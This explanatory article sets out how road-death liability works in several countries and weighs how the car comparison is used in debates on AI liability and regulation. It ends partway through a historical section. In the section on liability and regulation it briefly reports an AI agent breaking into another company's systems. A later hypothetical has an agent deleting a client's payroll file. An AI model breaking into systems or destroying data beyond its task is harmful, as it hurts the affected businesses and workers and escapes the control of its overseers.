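# Car-accident law as a model for AI liability: where the comparison holds and where it fails

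## How the law assigns responsibility for a death on the road

AI liability is the set of legal rules, still unsettled in most countries, that determine who must pay and who may face punishment when an AI system causes harm. Those held responsible could include the company that trained the system, the business that deployed it, the person who used it, and their insurers. People debating these rules often compare AI to the car, which is also useful, dangerous, and widely used. Over more than a century of crashes, courts and legislatures have developed detailed rules on who is responsible for a road death, but those rules differ more from one another, and from country to country, than people making the comparison usually assume.

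Under tort law, a branch of civil law, a person injured in a crash can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury for compensation. The state separately enforces driving rules and prosecutes crimes. A single death can lead to a lawsuit, a penalty for breaking driving rules, and a criminal prosecution at the same time.

In a hypothetical crash in California, a driver doing 38 miles an hour in a 35 zone on a dry evening looks down at a text message for three seconds, during which the car travels about 170 feet. It hits and kills a man in a marked crosswalk. The car has automatic emergency braking, but it does not engage. The man leaves a wife and two children. Five things may follow, each with its own claimant and its own test.

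| Track | Who brings it | What they must prove | How firmly | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suit | The family, against the driver | The driver took too little care, and this caused the death | More likely than not | Compensation |
| Insurance claim | The family, to the driver's insurer | Enough to convince the insurer that a suit would succeed | No formal standard | A settlement, normally within the policy limit |
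| Product liability claim | The family, against the carmaker | A defect in the car caused the death | More likely than not | Compensation |
| Vehicle code penalty | Police and a traffic court | The driver broke a rule of the road | Beyond reasonable doubt in California, less in some states | A fine, points on the licence |
| Homicide prosecution | The district attorney | Negligent driving caused the death; gross negligence for a felony | Beyond reasonable doubt | Jail or prison, a criminal record |

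The criminal and civil cases are decided separately. If a jury acquits the driver of manslaughter, it has found only that the prosecutor did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the family can still win its civil suit on the same facts.

### The family's suit and the meaning of care

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The family must show that the driver owed the dead man a duty of care, that the driver fell short of it, that the death would not have happened otherwise, that a death was a foreseeable result of driving this way, and how large the loss is. In a road case, nobody seriously disputes the duty, but the two sides do dispute the other points and whether the victim was careless too. If a jury puts the family's loss at 2 million dollars and finds the victim 20 percent at fault for walking out while looking at his own phone, the award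 drops to 1.6 million.

The best-known attempt to say exactly how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant aboard a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss if the accident happens (L). Care is lacking when

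B < P × L.

Suppose the driver had also put off a 100-dollar brake repair, and that skipping it carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a 500,000-dollar loss. The expected loss is 500 dollars, five times the price of the repair, so skipping it was negligent. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is 50 dollars, and a driver who skipped the repair would owe nothing even if the brakes did fail and somebody died. (Strictly, P × L should be the expected loss that the precaution removes. The repair here removes all of it.)

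Juries rarely see the formula. They are asked what a "reasonable person" would have done, and are not given a figure for P. They seldom need one in road cases, because legislators already weighed the risks against the burden of precautions when they wrote the vehicle code. In many US courts, an unexcused breach of a safety statute counts as negligence in itself, provided the statute was meant to prevent this kind of accident to this kind of victim. A driver who illegally read a text at the wheel therefore has little basis for denying negligence.

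The formula also has a gap, which the economist Steven Shavell described in 1980. Negligence controls how carefully people act but not how much they do. A trip might be worth 2 dollars to the driver but impose an expected loss of 3 dollars on other people, even if the driver takes every reasonable precaution. Society would be better off without the trip, but a careful driver owes nothing under negligence and so takes it. A court could close the gap only by asking whether each trip was worth making, and courts have no good way to find out.

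Strict liability, which makes people liable for the harm they cause however much care they took, puts the 3 dollars on the driver, who then stays at home. But victims who can count on compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure to accidents, and Shavell showed that no liability rule leads both drivers and victims to the right level of activity. Insurance also matters, because a driver who pays a flat annual premium is not charged for the added accident risk of one more trip under either rule. This advantage of strict liability therefore partly depends on insurers charging by the mile, or by something close to it.

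### Who actually pays

The driver in the invented crash will probably pay the family very little personally. The driver's liability insurer takes over the defence, estimates what a jury would award, and offers the family a settlement in exchange for dropping the claim. Road cases are so similar that some American law firms settle them in bulk and rarely go to trial.

The driver's insurance policy often limits the payment. Since 2025, California has required drivers to carry only $30,000 in liability coverage for a single death. If the loss is $2 million, the family must seek the rest from the driver's savings, any underinsured-motorist coverage of its own, or another defendant.

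England closed most of this gap long ago. According to Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, insurance against injury to others became compulsory in 1930, and the insurer pays once the driver admits liability or loses in court. When a driver has no insurance or nobody can trace the vehicle, the victim still receives compensation through agreements between the government and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the insurance industry funds.

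Insurance has also changed what courts mean by negligence. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, which a learner by definition cannot meet. Goudkamp treats the case as a small part of a wider habit that the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah called "stretching", in which judges who sympathise with injured people and know an insurer will pay demand more care than most drivers take. On this account, English drivers are nominally liable for negligence, but the standard applied to them is close to liability regardless of fault.

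### The claim against the carmaker

The family can bring a second civil claim over the emergency braking that never engaged, this time against the carmaker, a defendant with far more money. Product liability makes makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. If a badly soldered sensor kept this one car from detecting the pedestrian, the defect is in manufacture, and the maker is liable even if its factory took every possible care. If every car of the model misses pedestrians at dusk, the family must argue that the design is defective. If the maker did not warn in the manual that the system works poorly at dusk, the defect is in the warnings.

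Lawyers usually describe this liability as strict, and for manufacturing defects it is. For design defects, most American states weigh the risks of the design against its usefulness and ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, which is close to the Hand formula. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, which begins from these American rules, also observe that a design claim can turn into an inquiry that resembles negligence. They give the usual economic reason for suing the maker, which is that liability should rest on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, and a buyer can neither inspect a braking system for defects nor repair it.

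The two civil claims can both succeed. The driver should have been looking, and the car should perhaps have braked anyway. A jury can divide the loss between the driver and the manufacturer.

### The fine and the prosecution

A vehicle code is the statute that sets driving rules, licensing requirements and penalties, and the state enforces it whether or not anyone is hurt. To ticket the driver, the officer needs to show that he was holding the phone and reading it, but not that he meant any harm or that his driving caused the man's death. California's base penalty for a first phone offence is 20 dollars before surcharges, whether or not someone dies. Most drivers care more about getting points on their licence, or losing it, than about the fine.

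Homicide is different because most serious crimes require a mental element such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Legislatures have had to decide what degree of fault short of intent makes an unintended road death a crime, and they have set different thresholds.

California's Penal Code, as reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB1472*, separates vehicular manslaughter from ordinary involuntary manslaughter. To prove the felony, the prosecutor must show gross negligence, according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 592. Gross Vehicular Manslaughter*. A companion instruction, *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent* (2025), defines gross negligence as more than "ordinary carelessness, inattention, or mistake in judgment" and requires driving so reckless that it was likely to kill or badly hurt somebody. In *People v. Bennett*, the California Supreme Court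 applied an objective test, asking whether a reasonable person in the driver's position would have been aware of the risk, so a driver who gave it no thought can still be guilty. Many other states require a stricter form of recklessness for manslaughter, in which the driver must have seen the danger and gone ahead anyway.

California's lesser offence requires only ordinary negligence, the same fault that supports the family's civil suit, as the California Court of Appeal confirmed in *People v. Kumar* (2019). According to *Vehicular Manslaughter*, a guide by the Nieves Law Firm, a defence firm, gross negligence carries two, four or six years in prison, while the misdemeanour carries at most one year in county jail. A three-second glance at 38 miles an hour looks like the misdemeanour, though a prosecutor with evidence of a long text conversation at the wheel might charge gross negligence.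 In New York, the least serious homicide charge requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so the same driver might receive only traffic penalties.

British law also punishes ordinary carelessness when it causes a death. The offence has existed since August 2008, and its published text, *Causing death by careless, or inconsiderate, driving* (2012), covers anyone who kills by driving "without due care and attention". Causing death by dangerous driving is a more serious offence, though neither depends on what the driver was thinking. Allianz's *New UK law for tackling careless driving resulting in serious injury* (2022) explains that careless driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, while dangerous driving falls far below it.

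The invented driver would be close to the boundary between careless and dangerous driving. Under the Sentencing Council's 2022 draft guideline, *Causing death by careless or inconsiderate driving*, a "brief but avoidable distraction" is medium culpability, and sentences for the offence range from a community order to four years in prison. Allianz, however, gives distraction by a handheld phone as an example of dangerous driving. The Sentencing Council's *Causing death by dangerous driving* sets a range of 2 to 18 years for that offence, with a maximum of life.

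### Why payment is common and prison rare

Cycling UK (2017) reports that 1,568 people died on the roads of England and Wales in 2015, while courts convicted 122 people of causing death by dangerous driving and 176 of causing death by careless driving. That is about one conviction for every five deaths, even though the law there makes ordinary carelessness a crime when it kills. The ratio is rough because convictions often come a year or more after the crash and one crash can kill several people.

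Most cases drop out well before sentencing, which helps explain the gap. Sometimes the person at fault died in the crash. Sometimes the evidence makes carelessness likely but leaves a reasonable doubt, so the family can win compensation but the driver cannot be convicted. And where the law requires gross negligence or recklessness, a moment's inattention by an otherwise decent driver is not a serious crime, though it is the most common cause of fatal crashes. Lenient sentencing does not explain the gap, at least for the more serious offence. Of the 153 people sentenced for causing death by dangerous driving in 2020, 143 went straight to custody, according to the Sentencing Council, with an average term of 6.3 years before any reduction for a guilty plea.

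Compensation passes through none of these filters. An insurer has already collected premiums to cover this kind of event, and it loses money by fighting a claim it expects to lose. Its payment doesn't mean the law has forgiven the driver, because compensation depends on who should bear the loss, while prison depends on how blameworthy the driver was. The size of the loss is weak evidence of blame, since the same three-second glance on an emptier street would have killed nobody.

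### Germany and France

In American and English cases, a driver generally has to pay only if someone proves the driver was careless. The German and French statutes are much stricter.

In Germany, liability falls mainly on the vehicle's keeper (*Halter*), who is usually its owner. Under section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act*, the keeper must pay compensation for any death or injury the vehicle causes during its operation, and the only general excuse is force majeure. Teaching notes from Universität Augsburg describe this as an unforeseeable event unrelated to traffic, and say it is extremely rare. German courts also interpret "operation" broadly. A judgment published in translation by the University of Texas School of Law applies strict liability to a vehicle standing still on the roadway, and the Augsburg notes list a case in which someone was bitten by a dog that a car had just hit.

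Under section 18, the driver, unlike the keeper, is not liable if the damage was not the driver's fault. This is still harder on drivers than the Anglo-American rule, because the driver must prove the lack of fault. In exchange for strict liability, the *Road Traffic Act* caps damages for deaths and injuries from one event at 5 million euros in total, or 10 million where an automated driving function caused the damage. The cap does not apply to a keeper's liability under other laws, such as ordinary negligence law. A victim's own carelessness reduces the award, much as in California.

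France went further to protect pedestrians. The law of 5 July 1985, known as the loi Badinter, applies whenever a motor vehicle is "involved" in a traffic accident. Under the text reproduced in mafr.fr's *Loi du 5 juillet 1985* (2011), neither force majeure nor the act of a third person is a defence. An injured pedestrian, cyclist or passenger recovers in full for bodily injury unless the victim's own fault was both inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, reads "inexcusable" narrowly. A 1987 ruling, listed in the University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation*, confines it to a deliberate and exceptionally grave fault that exposes the victim to a danger he should have known about. Victims under 16 or over 70, and severely disabled people, lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the injury.

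If the man on the crosswalk had been looking at his phone, his family would lose part of its compensation in California and probably in Germany, but none in France. The family would also wait less there, because the insurer must make an offer within eight months of the accident and, under article 16, owes interest at double the legal rate if it is late.

Both statutes are stricter when a motorist injures someone who did not bring a dangerous machine to the road than when motorists injure one another. In France, a driver's own fault can reduce or eliminate that driver's compensation. In Germany, one keeper is not liable to another for an accident that the utmost care could not have prevented, unless a defect or mechanical failure caused it. That defence does not apply to a pedestrian's claim.

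If Goudkamp is right about stretching, the countries differ less in practice than their statutes suggest. The difference still matters when the driver really did everything right. A court in London or Sacramento should then leave the family to bear the loss, unlike a court in Munich or Lyon.

### Six road conditions

All these rules, strict or not, developed around a particular kind of accident, and they depend heavily on six features of ordinary driving, called "road conditions" below. No statute lists these six features. They are a test devised for the comparison with AI, because a rule may stop working where the feature it relies on is missing.

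1. There is an identifiable human driver. Someone was at the wheel, witnesses or a number plate can usually establish who, and that person had a state of mind for a criminal court to examine. Hit-and-run cases show how much depends on this, since England needs a special fund for them.

2. The harm reaches only a few victims. A bad crash kills a family or, rarely, a busload. Germany can cap liability at 5 million euros per event and still cover most of them.

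3. Losses are mostly independent: one driver's crash does not make a crash in the next town more likely. Suppose an insurer covers a million drivers, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance in a year of causing a 500,000-dollar loss. It should expect about 100 claims, and will very seldom see more than 130, so 65 dollars from each driver covers the claims in almost any year. Now suppose instead that one shared cause strikes all million drivers together or none of them. Each driver's risk is unchanged, but in the bad year the insurer owes 500 billion dollars. Losses that tend to happen together because they share a cause are correlated losses, and ordinary road insurance assumes there are few of them.

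4. Road users impose the risk on one another. Most adults who could be hit by a car also drive one, which makes it easier to accept a rule that leaves some losses where they fall. Pedestrians fit this condition badly, and French and German law treat them better for it.

5. The standard of care is familiar. Jurors, judges and police officers mostly drive, and they know without an expert what looking at a phone for three seconds means. The vehicle code fills in much of the rest.

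6. An insurer is able to pay. Compulsory cover turns a judgment against an ordinary household into money, up to the limit of the policy. California's 30,000-dollar minimum is a reminder that roads themselves meet this condition only in part.

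## How the car comparison is used in arguments about AI

Most people who compare AI with cars are thinking of only one part of this law. Which part depends on whether they picture AI as the car, the driver, or the whole traffic system. In 2025 and 2026 people drew at least five arguments from cars, some of which contradict each other. Much of this had already come up in California in 2024, during a fight over one bill.

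### Engines and kitchen knives: California in 2024

Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

Opponents of state senator Scott Wiener's AI bill said it was like making engine makers liable for car accidents. "And they are," Wiener answered in an interview with Vox's Kelsey Piper (2024). He was right that a crash victim can sue the engine's maker if the engine's design contributed to the crash, but he added that the victim must prove negligence, which is not required for a manufacturing defect. His bill was milder than car law because it imposed no strict liability, required no licence, and allowed only the state's Attorney General to sue under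 it.

Other supporters used cars too. Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature* opens with someone who builds an unusually dangerous car, skips the safety testing and releases it. If people die, that person will probably owe damages and might face criminal charges. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, backed the bill in a post quoted in Fortune (2024), arguing that governments regulate any product that may endanger the public.

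Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, opposed the bill without comparing AI to cars. In remarks that Columbia Journalism Review reprinted, he said AI is "like a kitchen knife", good for cutting onions and also for stabbing people. He thought governments should prevent the stabbing and not try to fit the knife with an off-switch. The choice of object matters because a stabbing victim hardly ever has a case against the knife maker, while a crash victim sometimes has one against the carmaker.

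In August 2024 legislators softened the bill so that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, Sherwood News reported. The change removed a part that resembled a vehicle code, under which police can stop a speeding driver who has hit nobody, and left a bill closer to tort law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway on 29 September 2024 (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish reports on how they will avoid catastrophic risks, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025). SB 53 creates neither a licence nor a new right to compensation. In car law, it probably most resembles the carmaker's duty to report defects to the government.

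### Society accepted deaths while cars improved

In October 2025 an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, about the possibility of one of its cars killing someone. She said society would accept such a death, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. The Daily Dot quoted her on how Waymo plans for it: "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.'"

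People make the same argument about AI in general that Mawakana made about cars. It has three premises: the technology brings large benefits, its accidents become rarer as engineers learn from them, and the public agreed to put up with the deaths in the meantime. On this view, a country that had demanded safe cars in 1900 would not have had cars at all.

The third premise is the doubtful one. An electric taxi killed Henry Bliss in New York in September 1899, the first such death in the United States. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* retells the story to argue that the history of transport should help lawmakers write new rules. In the decades after Bliss died, legislatures introduced driving licences, vehicle codes and compulsory insurance, and courts held carmakers liable for defects. The public accepted deaths alongside this growing body of law,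 and it is hard to say whether people would have accepted the deaths without it. The next section discusses how much of the later fall in deaths was due to that law. Mawakana also attached a condition, that society should hold companies to a high enough safety standard.

The bargain also depended on the people at risk mostly being drivers themselves, and on each crash being small enough that engineers and legislators could learn from thousands of them. This is a decent reason to be patient with scattered, ordinary accidents involving AI, but not to accept harms too large to tolerate even once.

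### The user is the driver

Thrun's knife analogy is one way to argue that responsibility belongs to whoever uses the system. The user chooses the task, can watch the work, and can stop it, just as a driver picks the route and steers the car. Businesses may not like this conclusion, since VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect any company whose AI agents run out of control to face substantial penalties, even if it meant no harm.

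Andy Kessler (2026) offers a way to limit the argument from car-accident law in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column of 27 September, though this is not his main subject. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver can read a book and has to take over only when alerted. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no driver within a limited area and in suitable weather. Kessler predicts that courts will usually blame the driver for a Level 2 crash and the carmaker for a Level 3 crash.

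The scale carries over to AI fairly easily, and *The Five Levels* (Shapiro, 2026) had already adapted it to tools that write software. A model that suggests code for a programmer to check is roughly at Level 2. An agent that works alone for an hour and asks for help when stuck is closer to Level 3. By Kessler's reasoning, the user is responsible for the model and the developer for the agent, because responsibility shifts when the developer tells the user they can stop watching.

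But a user who is supposed to watch the system may be unable to do it well, an objection that BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* makes about cars. Teams of a person and a machine are extremely hard to build in practice, even though their different strengths should in theory let them drive better together than either does alone. One of the article's examples is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver on board.

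AI agents make supervision even harder. If an agent takes 500 actions in an hour, a user who checks every one has about seven seconds for each and saves little time by using the agent. A contract can name this user as the driver, but it doesn't give them a driver's ability to steer or stop. The user may still be at fault for something earlier, such as giving an untested agent the password to the company's bank account, but that is ordinary carelessness and can be judged without comparing the user to a driver.

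### Liability can do the work of regulation

Kessler's main claim is that the threat of lawsuits pushes companies towards safety much more effectively than regulation does. His evidence is that BMW and Mercedes, which won approval in Germany in 2024 for Level 3 driving, both paused it in 2026 and went back to Level 2. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that the real reason was fear of liability. He sees the same fear growing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which he calls the Mercedes and BMW of AI.

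The column appeared during a wider dispute. An OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. He wrote, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026), which quotes this reply, is hostile to Sacks but agrees with him that liability is a key issue.

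Lawsuits can replace regulation only if companies can foresee what they will owe and have enough money or insurance to pay it. Courts must also be able to tell careful developers from careless ones, and must do so before the damage becomes too great to compensate.

Kessler's example supports his argument less than it appears to. He infers the carmakers' motive almost entirely from the timing. He also says that both companies needed a regulator's approval before they could sell Level 3, so any pressure from liability was in addition to regulation. A carmaker that goes back to Level 2 makes the driver responsible again, which may or may not prevent crashes. If bored Level 2 drivers crash more often than Level 3 software does, fear of liability made the roads more dangerous. An AI developer could shift responsibility to its users much more easily, by adding a line to its terms of service that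 tells them to check everything.

Ten days before Kessler's column, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). Marcus agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is an argument against regulation, since commercial aviation has and needs both liability and regulation. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, extended the point to cars, drugs and finance. She wrote that government standards, verification, incident investigation and liability operate together in those industries.

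At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how several existing laws applied to AI. According to Marcus, Hawley now wants both an agency and a right to sue.

Besides slow courts, relying on liability alone has a drawback that gets less attention. VandeHei and Allen point out that a company that warns honestly about its product also creates evidence that it foresaw the harm, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. The effect could be smaller than VandeHei and Allen fear, because defence lawyers will use the same warnings to show that the company took safety seriously. A legal duty to report incidents, which is on Kornbluh's list, takes away the company's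 choice to keep quiet. That may be the best reason to have both regulation and liability.

Some people who want few rules of any kind are also sceptical of lawsuits. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar in Texas, has argued that the norms of AI are too new for tort law to rely on and that judges lack the expertise to apply it consistently. In terms of the car comparison, he is saying that AI lacks the familiar standard of care that driving has, and few jurors do have a sense of how much testing an AI model needs. The Institute for Law & AI replies that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation, and it defends liability as the most suitable tool for many of AI's risks.

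Sacks's narrower worry, that official approval could shield companies from lawsuits, has some basis in car law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose other restraints. It did so even though, under the American vehicle safety statute, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who would disagree with Sacks on most other issues, shares his suspicion. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she accuses AI companies of seeking a regulator of their own and an end to state laws.

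The European Union is about to combine the two approaches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, and presents this as the choice Sacks is asking for. But the EU also has the AI Act, which imposes duties on developers before anyone is hurt, so its position is closer to Kornbluh's.

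### AI needs licences and rules of the road

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asks in *The government must move more quickly on AI regulation* why anyone should expect less for AI than for new cars, which nobody would design without road safety laws. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) called SB 1047 America's best opportunity so far to set "rules of the road" for AI. The reasoning is that the main dangers are known well enough to write rules against them, that an authority can check compliance, and that lawsuits come only after people have been harmed.

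"Rules of the road" can mean that governments approve vehicle designs, license drivers, or regulate conduct such as speeding. Someone can support one of these for AI and reject another, as Wiener did when he refused to include a licensing requirement in a bill that its supporters compared to traffic rules.

Licensing is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI. A driving examiner watches a person drive for well under an hour and infers that they will drive tolerably next month. This works because examiners know how human skill carries over from one street to the next. AI models sometimes do well on a test and then fail at a task that looks easier. One licence would also cover every copy of a model, so passing a model by mistake would matter far more than passing one bad driver.

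Opponents of SB 1047 argued more broadly that lawmakers should regulate uses of general-purpose technology, not the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender or a lorry, for example, and only the lorry needs a number plate. Regulating uses works well when the danger depends on how the technology is used, but badly when the model itself has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, because every later user gets that ability and the developer is in the best position to limit it.

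The car comparison also comes up in arguments about who should write the rules. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Frazier and Adam Thierer count more than 1,500 AI proposals pending across the United States, and they want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. American car law is divided in a similar way. The federal government sets standards for vehicle design, while states license drivers and write traffic rules. But the federal standards for cars exist, and Frazier and Thierer say much more about what states should stop doing than about what federal standards for AI would require.

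### A system safer than people should be welcome

Frazier and Thierer base their case mainly on the more than 278,000 people who died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills that would have created a national framework for driverless cars. They argue that excessive caution fills an "invisible graveyard" with people whom a delayed technology would have saved. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025), Bruce Schneier quoted a neurosurgeon who had made a similar case in the New York Times. Doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and the surgeon thought driverless cars had reached that point.

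If the safety figures are right, this is a powerful argument, and anyone who would ban a safer driver needs to justify the deaths that would result. But the number of lives already lost may be far smaller than the figure Frazier and Thierer begin with. If driverless cars had covered 1 percent of American miles in those seven years, with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile, they would have saved about 2,200 people. That is a great many, but less than 1 percent of the starting figure. Frazier and Thierer concede that nobody can blame all the deaths on opponents of the bills.

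Schneier contrasts the surgeon's view with *Driving Intelligence*, a book that also compares driverless cars to medicine but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a drug company cannot avoid the rules for testing a cancer drug by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. This is a weak argument for stopping driverless cars, because drug trials do continue after deaths if patients on the drug are doing better than the others. But patients in a trial have consented, unlike a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi, and an independent board can halt the trial. The medical comparison therefore seems to favour quick adoption under closer supervision than either side asks for.

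Measuring the safety of a self-driving fleet is also difficult because deaths are rare. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that a fleet does no worse, a tester needs about 250 million miles without a death. Showing that it does slightly better takes far more. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier cites, gives estimates from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions. Fleets are much larger now, and injuries provide evidence sooner because they are more common. But after a major software update, the earlier miles count for less, because the new version drives differently in some respects.

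Schneier observes that people judge a death differently when a computer was driving, and he expects this to change with experience. It had not changed much by the summer of 2026. In an essay on the future of robotaxis in Britain, James O'Malley (2026) describes a collision on 27 June between a Waymo taxi and a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London. Many people who saw a photograph online took the collision as proof that self-driving cars should not be on British streets.

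A single crash by a self-driving car doesn't prove that such cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but the public may have some reason to pay more attention to it than to a crash caused by a person. A tired driver's crash is not evidence about other drivers. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation moves human error from driving to programming, where it is hidden and harder to deal with. Such an error may be present in every car that runs the same software.

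A good safety record also doesn't settle who should pay for the harm a system causes, though it is relevant to whether the system should be allowed at all. A surgeon with the best results in the hospital still owes compensation for a careless operation, and a robotaxi company that halves road deaths can still owe compensation to the families of the people its cars kill.

The argument has less evidence to support it outside driving. Driving has a natural unit of measurement, the mile, and a century of data on deaths per mile. There is no agreed figure for how often human bookkeepers, programmers or friends giving medical advice cause serious harm, and no agreed unit for measuring it. Frazier and Thierer take a conclusion that many millions of miles of driving may support for driverless cars and apply it to the training of leading AI models, which have no comparable record.

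### Car, driver or traffic system

In a hypothetical case, an accounting firm lets an AI agent reconcile its clients' books overnight. The agent deletes a client's payroll file, so 40 employees are paid a week late. Who should be liable depends on what the agent is compared to.

| AI as | Who answers for the late wages | Policy this favours |
|---|---|---|
| The car | The firm, which chose the task and gave the agent access; the developer only if the agent was defective | Negligence and product liability, with no new agency |
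| The driver | The developer, which trained the agent and can retrain it; the firm was more like a taxi passenger | Tests and licences, and a welcome for agents that make fewer mistakes than bookkeepers |
| The traffic system | Perhaps nobody alone, since the backups, the access settings and the bank's software all let the error through | Shared technical rules, incident investigation and a compensation fund |

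Sacks's position follows naturally if AI is a product like a car. It looks odd if AI is a driver, because American states require a driving test even though victims can sue drivers. The firm's liability changes just as much with its role in the comparison, since a driver pays first and a passenger would normally pay nothing.

Even people who agree that AI is the car can disagree about whom to regulate. Vox's writer used a dangerous car to defend SB 1047, and The Trichordist's *Meet the New AI Boss, Worse Than the Old Internet Boss* uses exploding petrol tanks to defend a federal bill that would put new duties on AI companies. Thrun, who compared AI to a knife, also treated it as a product, but he concluded that governments should concentrate on the people who misuse it.

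Companies have an incentive to switch between describing an AI system as a driver and as a car. They present it as a driver when they advertise its record against human performance, but treat it as a car when they point out after an accident that the user agreed to supervise it. Kessler makes fun of the name of Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which combines both descriptions.

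## What made American driving safer: courts, insurers and regulators

American driving is much safer than it was a century ago. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By 2025 the figure was 1.10, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety. Over that century courts made drivers and carmakers pay for more of the harm they caused, governments built better roads and set standards for cars, and hospitals learned to save people who would once have died. The studies that try to separate these causes attribute some of the improvement to liability, though probably not most of it. That is less than people sometimes assume when they expect lawsuits to make AI safe.

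### A century of road deaths

| Year | Deaths | Per 100 million miles | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 24 | 12 |
| 1937 | 37,800 | 14 | 29 |
| 1960 | 36,400 | 5.1 | 20 |
| 1965 | 47,100 | 5.3 | 24 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 1980 | 51,100 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 2000 | 41,900 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 2014 | 32,700 | 1.08 | 10 |
| 2021 | 43,200 | 1.38 | 13 |
| 2025 | 36,600 | 1.10 | 11 |

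Deaths per person peaked in 1937 and total deaths in 1972, long after deaths per mile had started to fall, because Americans drove about 23 times as far in 1972 as in 1921. This fits Shavell's point that negligence law controls how carefully people drive but not how much they drive.

The latest official figure, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 traffic deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) calls this the lowest rate since 2014. The rate for all of 2026 will probably be a little higher, because the first half of the year is usually safer than the second.

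The death rate per mile fell by 78 percent between 1921 and 1965, when the country had tort law but no federal safety standards for cars, and by 79 percent in the 60 years after that. A defender of liability could cite the earlier decline, but much of it came from paved roads, traffic signals and drivers who had learned to drive, and a country can only make those improvements once. The rate had also stopped falling by 1965. It was 5.32 in 1958, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003), and still 5.3 in 1965, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

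By 1975, nine years after Congress acted, the rate was 3.4. Even that drop isn't clear evidence that regulation worked, because deaths fell by about a sixth between 1973 and 1974, when an oil embargo made petrol scarce and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

### Courts reach the carmaker

In 1900 an injured motorist could rarely sue the company that built the car. American courts had adopted an English rule from 1842 under which a maker owed a duty of care only to people it had a contract with, and a carmaker's contracts were usually with dealers. Courts made an exception for things dangerous by nature, such as a jar of poisonous belladonna that a supplier had labelled as dandelion extract.

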